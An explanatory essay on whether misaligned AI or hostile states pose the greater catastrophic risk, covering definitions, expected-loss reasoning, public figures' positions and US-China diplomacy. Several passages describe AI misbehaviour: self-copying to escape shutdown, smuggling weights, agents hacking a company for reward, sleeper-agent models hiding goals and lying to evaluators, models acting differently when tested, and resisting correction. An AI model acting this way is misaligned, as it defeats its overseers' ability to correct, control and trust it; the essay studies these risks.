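# Is misaligned AI a greater danger than hostile states? How the comparison is argued

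## What is being compared?

Some writers on catastrophic risk think an advanced AI with the wrong goals would threaten humanity more than any hostile state does. Others think a hostile state with advanced AI is the greater danger, especially if it gets the technology first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote a blunt version of the second view from an essay on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

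The disagreement matters for policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach human-level AI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a rival might win such a race, that the race might start a war, and that humanity might lose control of the AI it had built. Such writers use *AI race* to mean a competition in which states or companies put being first ahead of caution.

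### The dangers from AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. One such system could draft a court brief, design a drug trial and audit a bank as well as the best professionals in each field. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, requires only that a system equal human performance on almost all cognitive tasks. This difference probably helps explain why a few people say AGI has already arrived while others think it is decades away.

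*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The board game Go is a narrow example of such superiority. Ke Jie, one of the greatest human players, called the program AlphaGo Master a "God of Go". Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks his audience to imagine that sort of superiority across many domains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, includes economic, scientific and military capacities in its definition of superintelligence, the ones that would matter in a contest with a state.

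A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Collecting the coin and going to that place had looked identical in training, so watching the agent in training could not have exposed the mistake. A misaligned system can also do harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues illustrate this with the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

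*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. An example would be an AI that copied itself onto computers its owners could not reach and kept running after they tried to shut it down. A takeover by AI is the extreme form. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that an AI that acts unreliably for a while and then accepts correction meets the European definition but not the report's.

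Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed three bands of loss of control, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. *Deviation* covers harm too small to have national consequences. *Bounded* loss of control does severe damage that people can still contain, with difficulty. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Any ranking depends heavily on which band is meant. If a chatbot slipping past a guardrail counts, loss of control is certain, because it has already happened, but mostly trivial. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face also seems to belong in the lowest band, though Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The claim that AI is a greater danger than hostile states concerns strict loss of control. Even that would not necessarily mean extinction, since *AI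 Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes in which people survive but remain marginalised indefinitely.

*Misuse* is harm that people or states cause using an AI that does what they ask, such as a hacker using one to attack critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues, who give that example, define misuse more narrowly, requiring the user to act against the developer's intent. Under their definition, a government that built its own AI for conquest would not be misusing it, because the government would be the developer. A comparison with hostile states therefore needs the wider definition.

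Solving alignment would not remove the danger of misuse and might increase it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants is a better tool for an owner with bad aims. Misalignment and misuse can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Nielsen thinks the distinction gets too much attention, because the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not the system itself goes rogue.

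### The dangers from a hostile state

A *hostile state* is a government able and willing to do grave harm to other nations through war, coercion, conquest or lasting oppression. These harms differ in who suffers and for how long.

War can be catastrophic even if nobody wins it. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage nuclear powers to hand launch decisions to machines. They also worry that it could turn a crisis over Taiwan into fighting, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

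Conquest and coercion do require one side to have an advantage over its rivals. A state with a missile defence that stopped every attack could threaten its rivals with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation, and might get its way without firing one. The most extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

The winner of a race to superintelligence might impose lasting oppression. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to stay ahead in AI, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule endure. When a political order becomes practically impossible to end, this is usually called *lock-in*. Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable because superintelligence could aid coercion and manipulation, but add that an American monopoly could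 empower dictators at home.

These dangers can occur separately. A nuclear war might leave no government strong enough to dominate anyone, and a bloodless surrender might begin centuries of oppression. A hostile state can also be a *risk factor*, meaning that it makes catastrophes more likely without being their direct cause. For instance, fear of it might lead another country to skip safety tests.

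### Threats to a nation and threats to humanity

The claim about misaligned AI concerns humanity, whereas most security policy concerns the nation. Suppose that a country of 50 million people faces conquest by its neighbour. The loss would be close to total for that country, but it would fall on about 0.6% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The country's government could sensibly treat the neighbour as its first concern while agreeing that misaligned AI is the larger danger to the species. Very few threats to a nation could cause human extinction, but anything that did, including misaligned AI, would kill that country's citizens too.

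Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction within the argument for racing. If the argument appeals to national self-interest, it is enough that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains a decisive strategic advantage. To show that racing would be best for everyone, the argument also needs the premise that the world would go much better if this particular country won. That premise needs defending, perhaps on the ground that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power.

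The point is older than the debate about AI. During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", to live under Soviet rule or die in a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) objected that a plausible argument from consequences against nuclear deterrence could not rest only on which was better for Americans, because that would leave out people in enemy and neutral countries and, perhaps most importantly, future generations.

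### Four meanings of "larger risk"

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and hostile states and still disagree about which is the larger risk, because "larger" can mean more probable, worse if it happened, greater in expected loss, or more worth working on now.

*Expected loss* combines the first two. It is the probability of an event over a stated period multiplied by the harm the event would do:

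$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability} \times \text{harm}$$

The two risks have to be measured over the same period. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century, so it is greater than a risk of 1% a century, even though the figure is smaller.

The following example and its probabilities are invented, though writers such as the philosopher Toby Ord have offered real estimates. Both probabilities cover the same period.

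| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe A | 10% | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Catastrophe B | 1% | 8.2 billion (everyone) | 82 million |

If only people now alive count, A is the larger risk by two of the three measures so far. It is more probable and has the larger expected loss, but B is worse if it happens.

Counting future generations reverses the result on expected loss. Suppose humanity recovers from A, so that A costs few future lives, and *F* is the number of future people who would never live because of B. B then has the larger expected loss whenever 1% of (8.2 billion + *F*) exceeds 100 million. This happens once *F* passes 1.8 billion, which is less than a quarter of the people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), puts humanity's potential at no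 fewer than 10^16 future lives. On that figure, B's expected loss is a million times A's, and it would stay larger until B's probability fell to about one in a hundred million. If only one of two threats could cause extinction, a person who accepts this calculation has more or less settled the ranking before looking at any evidence about AI or states. Some will take that as a reason to distrust the calculation. There are other ways to choose under uncertainty, including precautionary principles that do not simply multiply losses by their probabilities and add the results.

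Which risk to work on now depends on how much difference the work would make. Suppose the same money could halve the chance of B or cut the chance of A by a tenth. Spending it on B would save 41 million expected lives, and spending it on A would save 10 million. Even someone who counted only the living, and so thought A the larger risk, would do better to spend the money on B.

Ordinary people also separate these questions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be to become society's very highest priority. The median American answers were 5% and 30%, and the median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%. In a separate experiment, a short course in expected-value reasoning did not change how American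 participants ranked extinction against other problems. A poll on which threat is likelier would therefore be weak evidence of which one the public wants governments to tackle first.

### Why many writers treat extinction separately

The best-known argument comes from the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He asked which is greater, the difference between peace and the first war or the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the former, and a count of deaths supports them. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill 82 million more.

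Parfit thought the second difference "very much greater". He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the first war can rebuild, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead of them, whereas the second war would end it. He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness of everyone who might have lived. Others care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements would probably come in later centuries. So the argument does not depend on thinking that more people are better, but it does depend on recovery after the first war and on a future worth having.

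Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's comparison to the public, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Among the 213 British participants who saw no extra prompt and ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying to be the greater one. The share was 50% in a group reminded about the long-term future, and 77% in a group told that the survivors' descendants would live very long and happily. The figures were lower in an American sample but followed the same pattern. The result does not refute Parfit, who had predicted that most people would disagree with him. But it means that a ranking which puts extinction in a class of its own relies on a judgement that most people do not make unprompted, and that about half the British participants who read the reminder still rejected.

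Writers on catastrophic risk use two terms for this distinction. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, and each study sets its own threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who speak simply of "catastrophic" risks, use 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A hostile state could cause that loss without causing extinction, since a tyranny that never ended could close off the future while leaving billions alive. Parfit's reasoning would then apply to it too, though people dispute whether foreign rule would be as bad as extinction.

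## Who ranks AI above hostile states, and who ranks them the other way?

Few public figures explicitly rank the two dangers. Most name one danger and recommend a policy, leaving their audience to infer the comparison.

### Putting AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is an exception. In his *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI models. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the ban.

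Ranking misaligned AI above hostile states hardly depends on which country builds the AI. Yudkowsky thought the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone in both the United States and China. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In a debate about the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. That second judgment seems too quick. If, for illustration, a nuclear exchange would kill 4 billion people and an enforced ban would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, the ban would save 820 million expected lives, which would justify raising the chance of nuclear war by up to about 20 percentage points. But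 if bombing a Chinese data centre made nuclear war almost certain, as this reader seems to have feared, the ban would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

So a lot depends on how a nuclear-armed country would respond to a strike. Another reader pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, though, so those strikes are weak evidence of how China would respond.

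The physicist Max Tegmark also considers AI the greater danger, but he appeals to American self-interest. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI before its adversaries do. He says this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks a race to AGI would be suicidal because engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

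Tegmark notes that supporters of the entente accept that machines smarter than people could take over, but expect to keep control of them. He considers it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies keep scaling up quickly. He bases this largely on his knowledge of the field, as his research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, but someone with the same experience could be more hopeful. A commenter on his essay suggested that the disagreement depends mainly on whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less eternal authoritarianism.

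### Putting a rival state first

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. He fears that China's Communist Party will export its AI system wherever it powers 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road programme or provides apps such as TikTok. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen thinks that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and that the West should therefore pursue the technology as forcefully and quickly as possible.

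The harm Andreessen describes is a loss of freedom. He does not weigh it against extinction, because he denies that AI could cause extinction. In the passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes, he says AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone "because it's not alive". He thinks it is no more likely to turn on people than a toaster.

If misaligned AI poses no danger, almost any real threat from China outranks it. But AI doesn't seem to need to be alive to be dangerous. Tegmark gives the example of someone running from a heat-seeking missile, who would not care whether it was conscious or had goals in a human sense. Andreessen (2023) also describes AI as a technology that people own and control, which is hard to reconcile with a statement Tegmark quotes from elsewhere, in which Andreessen calls it "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable". Perhaps he meant that governments could not control it.

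Official American documents tend to imply a ranking without stating one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and treats AI as a contest for global dominance, although it also recommends research on how to interpret and control AI systems. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's summary: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

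These statements show what the government wants to do, but not that anyone in it compared the chance of a Chinese victory with the chance of losing control of an American AI and judged the first worse.

### Fearing both, or fearing people

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears both dangers. In the 2024 essay that Tegmark replied to, he proposed that democracies take a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing their supply chains, scaling quickly and limiting adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share its benefits with countries that supported them. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

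By September 2026 he was also calling for a more measured pace. In a new essay, he argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). But he still wanted democracies to stay ahead of China. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he supported chip restrictions that would slow China enough to widen the American lead.

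The two halves of this position are compatible if a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful, but they conflict if the restrictions persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is a way of holding China back.

Others fear what people will do with AI more than what AI will do by itself. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, discounts the risk of extinction because he believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. The first belief depends on intelligence bringing concern for humans, which people worried about misalignment deny.

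Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks there is a much higher risk that people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. He says the Trump administration has supplied the clearest evidence of this danger, so the people he fears include his own government. He is therefore not an ally of Andreessen, and his view does not fit a ranking that includes only misaligned AI and foreign enemies.

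### How Beijing describes the danger

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Chen puts AI at the centre of the world's technological contest and calls it "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig, 2026).

Most of the dangers Chen lists are things that foreigners and other enemies might do to China. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warns that "hostile forces" can use AI-generated text and video, along with automated accounts, to spread political rumours cheaply and widely, which he calls "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks, foreign spies who use AI to gather sensitive data, Chinese users who leak secrets by typing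 them into foreign products, and foreign restrictions on advanced technology. Infobae reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cybersecurity threats, and cited the American use of AI in the war against Iran as evidence that warfare had changed.

Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that human extinction does not appear in the essay. The ministry has emphasised conventional security threats since at least 2023. In November of that year it published an article whose main headings were data theft, cyberattacks, economic security and military security, as summarised in Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

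Chen and Andreessen each fear AI mainly as a tool of the other's political system. Infobae quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who concluded that Beijing was approaching AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than as a shared humanitarian mission.

One essay does not represent the whole Chinese position, particularly when its author's job is to find foreign threats. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a government policy document from the same month, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Its drafters warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that the possibility of its exceeding human control demanded vigilance. President Xi Jinping has told Trump that AI must stay under human control.

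Chinese officials are less willing to accept the warning when it comes from American companies. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid, called Amodei's September essay a Cold War manual for containing China's AI development, as Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "threat narratives" would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together.

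Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, offered a different explanation for the gap. Thorbecke reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". If he is right, the gap partly reflects how advanced each country's AI companies are, and Beijing's ranking could change as Chinese systems improve.

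### What the two governments have agreed

In late September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their announcements side by side, and they are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't limit the dialogue to systems far beyond human ability.

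On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

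Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (2026) says that when an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

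The US and China remained rivals throughout. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen that week, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of it, though he added that "we have to watch it".

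None of this shows which danger either government thinks is larger. A rule that keeps people involved in military decisions protects against both a misaligned system and an accidental war between states. An incident channel requires little and is useful whichever danger is larger, though it might fail when needed. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

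### Official rankings and opinion polls

Official threat rankings mostly don't address this comparison. The Annual Threat Assessment, in which American intelligence agencies describe threats to the United States, is organised around adversaries. The March 2025 edition began with criminal and terrorist groups and then covered China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It discussed AI largely as a technology that those adversaries could use, and one in which China wanted to overtake the United States by 2030. An assessment organised this way reveals little about how intelligence officers would rank a misaligned American system, because such a system wouldn't count as an adversary until something had gone wrong.

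The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts and leaders, puts AI and war on one list. Asked which risk was most likely to trigger a material global crisis in 2026, 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures between states, and 14% chose armed conflict between or within states. When respondents rated how severe each risk would be over longer periods, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, while armed conflict was outside the top ten over ten years.

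This result for the 2030s supports the people who put AI first less strongly than it appears to. The AI category covers almost any harm, intended or not, to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so someone worried about unemployment and someone worried about extinction would both have given it a high score. The survey also splits the danger from hostile states across several categories, including armed conflict, geoeconomic confrontation and cyber insecurity, so each looks smaller than the combined danger.

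Public polls often ask about AI alone. Franzen reports a Blue Rose Research poll, dated 9 September 2026, with roughly 2,300 responses, in which 64% said advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival eventually and 80% expected AI to cost many people their jobs in the next five to ten years. Franzen notes that the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has accused it of using leading questions in its AI polling.

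Even a perfectly worded question would not have produced a ranking, because the pollsters did not ask the same people whether nuclear war or China threatened humanity's survival. A respondent could easily have said yes to all three. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit, and a comparison with the risk of war would need one.

### Whose interests do the rankings serve?

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Andreessen's essay has a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", after the two groups that supported the American prohibition of alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought drink was harmful, and the bootleggers made money from the ban. In his analogy, the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from rules that kept out smaller competitors. Fortune (2023) describes this worry as regulatory capture, in which wealthy companies design rules that only they can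 meet.

Talk of extinction could also help AI companies by making their products sound extraordinarily powerful. Tegmark grants that executives have an incentive to overhype their technology to investors. But he points to people who lack that incentive, such as the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and to employees who put their stock options at risk by speaking out.

The opposite charge is that American companies profit from fear of China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that American actors created the story of a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say this story has taken hold in the United States, and cite a 2026 paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examine technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. China could still be racing even if the story benefits the people who tell it.

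There is some direct evidence that the story is useful. Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, said in 2023 that once someone mentioned China, the response in Washington became "we need American A.I. to succeed" (Fortune, 2023). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" are important. Such actions would also help Meta.

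But interests predict poorly which danger a company will emphasise, because an American AI company can gain from either. Fear of China brings political support and looser rules. Fear of AI may bring strict rules that an established company can afford to follow but a start-up can't. Amodei voices both fears, and a cynic could attribute both to self-interest. Meta's leaders don't even emphasise the same danger. Three months after Zuckerberg's remark, the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

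The charge of self-interest is least convincing against people who lose something by speaking out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". It is hard to see what he gained commercially. His resignation is good evidence that some insiders believe the warnings, though he could be sincere and still overestimate the danger.

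## Why would a misaligned AI be more dangerous than any state?

People who rank misaligned AI above every hostile state usually rely on six claims:

1. AI could come to exceed the abilities of any state.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so it would probably seek both.
4. It need not have any stake in human survival.
5. The checks that restrain states, such as deterrence and dependence on soldiers, would not restrain it.
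6. Humanity could not undo the failure.

Many states have sought power for ends that other people hated. A misaligned AI would be a worse kind of threat mainly if it were more capable than all of them, did not need people, and escaped the checks that states face.

### Could AI outmatch a state?

In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that a superintelligence would amount to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such an AI to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

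MIRI argues that AI won't stall at the human level, noting that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. It concedes that experiments take time no matter how fast the experimenter thinks, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip a hundred times quicker. But it expects a superintelligence to plan carefully and to favour tiny machines or microbes, which it could test quickly.

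In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he criticises, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months. Less than a year later, it is a thousand times its starting level and days from becoming infinite. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

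He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas are getting harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips are approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

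Bottlenecks are another reason. Suppose nine-tenths of the time spent improving an AI goes on work that AI can speed up, and the rest on work that it can't, such as building a chip factory. If the first kind of work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

A thousandfold gain on nine-tenths of the work makes the whole process only 9.9 times faster, and no gain could take it past ten.

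These are good reasons to doubt Bostrom's curve, but they don't show that AI will remain weaker than a state. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. An earlier sceptical paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), rejects runaway growth but doesn't predict that AI will fail to become superhuman. One of Thorstad's examples also shows that progress can continue as research becomes less productive. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years because the industry put in far more labour and capital. Copies of an AI researcher could supply the extra labour, but not the factories.

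A slower rise might still be enough. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. That is ten times the normal pace, though only a thousandth of the speed-up MIRI describes. A country with the weapons of 2025 would almost certainly defeat one with the weapons of 1925. But the AI would have to keep the progress to itself, which would be harder the slower the progress was.

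The political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic objection, asking how anyone can "constructively define something" that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

The reply works against anyone who treats vagueness as evidence of low probability. One can also define superintelligence by its results without knowing how it would achieve them. A chess amateur can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which move will decide the game, because both sides start with equal pieces. In a conflict with an AI, however, people would start with the armies, the power stations and the chip factories, and nobody knows how large an intellectual advantage would have to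 be to make up for that. Fearon himself doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal.

### Would its goals be wrong?

Engineers write a learning algorithm that adjusts a modern AI's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it. MIRI compares this process to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but left people with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

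Developers therefore have to choose a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, which researchers call *outer alignment*, and get the system to adopt that goal, which they call *inner alignment*. MIRI considers both problems unsolved. It sees inner alignment as the more fundamental one, because a perfect goal is useless if nobody can instil it.

But an AI with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily be a catastrophe. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mentions several ways things could go well enough. Even imperfect control might give a system minimal respect for people. Training might teach it never to use certain means, much as most people would not kill for a promotion. Companies might refuse to deploy systems that lacked such restraint, and progress in language models might make it easier to give an AI desirable goals.

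Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this sort of hope the alignment survival story, in which humanity survives extremely powerful AI because people succeed in aligning it with human values. One challenge they raise is that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. Others hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths for itself. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligent creatures would converge on the same morality, and that an AI might recognise moral truths without acting on them.

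Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence from real systems in 2023 and found, according to Rendall and colleagues, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Since then, researchers have learned more about deception. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper of January 2024, as MIRI describes it, a model kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations and calculated, though incompetently, when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment showed that a model can conceal a goal, but not that ordinary training produces bad goals.

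More recent systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra on this point. The finding weakens the hope that companies would refuse to deploy dangerous systems, because a dangerous system might pass the tests. No one yet knows what goals a far more capable system would have.

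### Why would it seek power?

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, energy and computing power, and an AI can't pursue its goal after someone has switched it off. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win, without any hatred of its opponent. An AI with the wrong goal might likewise resist correction, because once corrected it would no longer pursue that goal.

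Money and power are useful to people too, yet most people never try to take over a country. In a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that the reasoning "proves too much". Someone replied that a powerful, unified human agent who cared nothing for other people's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity. A few dictators have come close to that description. But the same person found it hard to predict what an agent would do if it were less unified or not completely indifferent, and real AIs might well be both.

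A lot also depends on how much the AI's goal demands. Bales compares two trading systems. The first has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute, and the second has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has almost no use for political power, while the second could always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AIs will have such unlimited goals.

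MIRI thinks companies will build strongly goal-directed systems because customers want AI that can finish long projects despite obstacles. Nielsen agrees that the market rewards autonomy, and gives trading systems, personal assistants and military robots as examples. But an AI can be persistent enough to finish a long project without being insatiable. For example, an AI that spends ten years building a railway could stop when the trains run.

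### What would it take to disempower humanity?

Even a power-seeking AI would not necessarily leave people powerless. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to get things done, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence gives AI a reason to seek power-to, so the argument needs a further step to show that people would lose power.

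Bales describes three things AIs might do to humanity. In *domination*, AIs exercise illegitimate control over what people do. In *incapacitation*, they destroy people's ability to build good lives, for instance by depriving them of food and shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, they remove humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. Disenfranchisement could happen without the other two. If AIs took the rest of the galaxy but left humanity most of Earth, people might live well while having no say in most of what happened.

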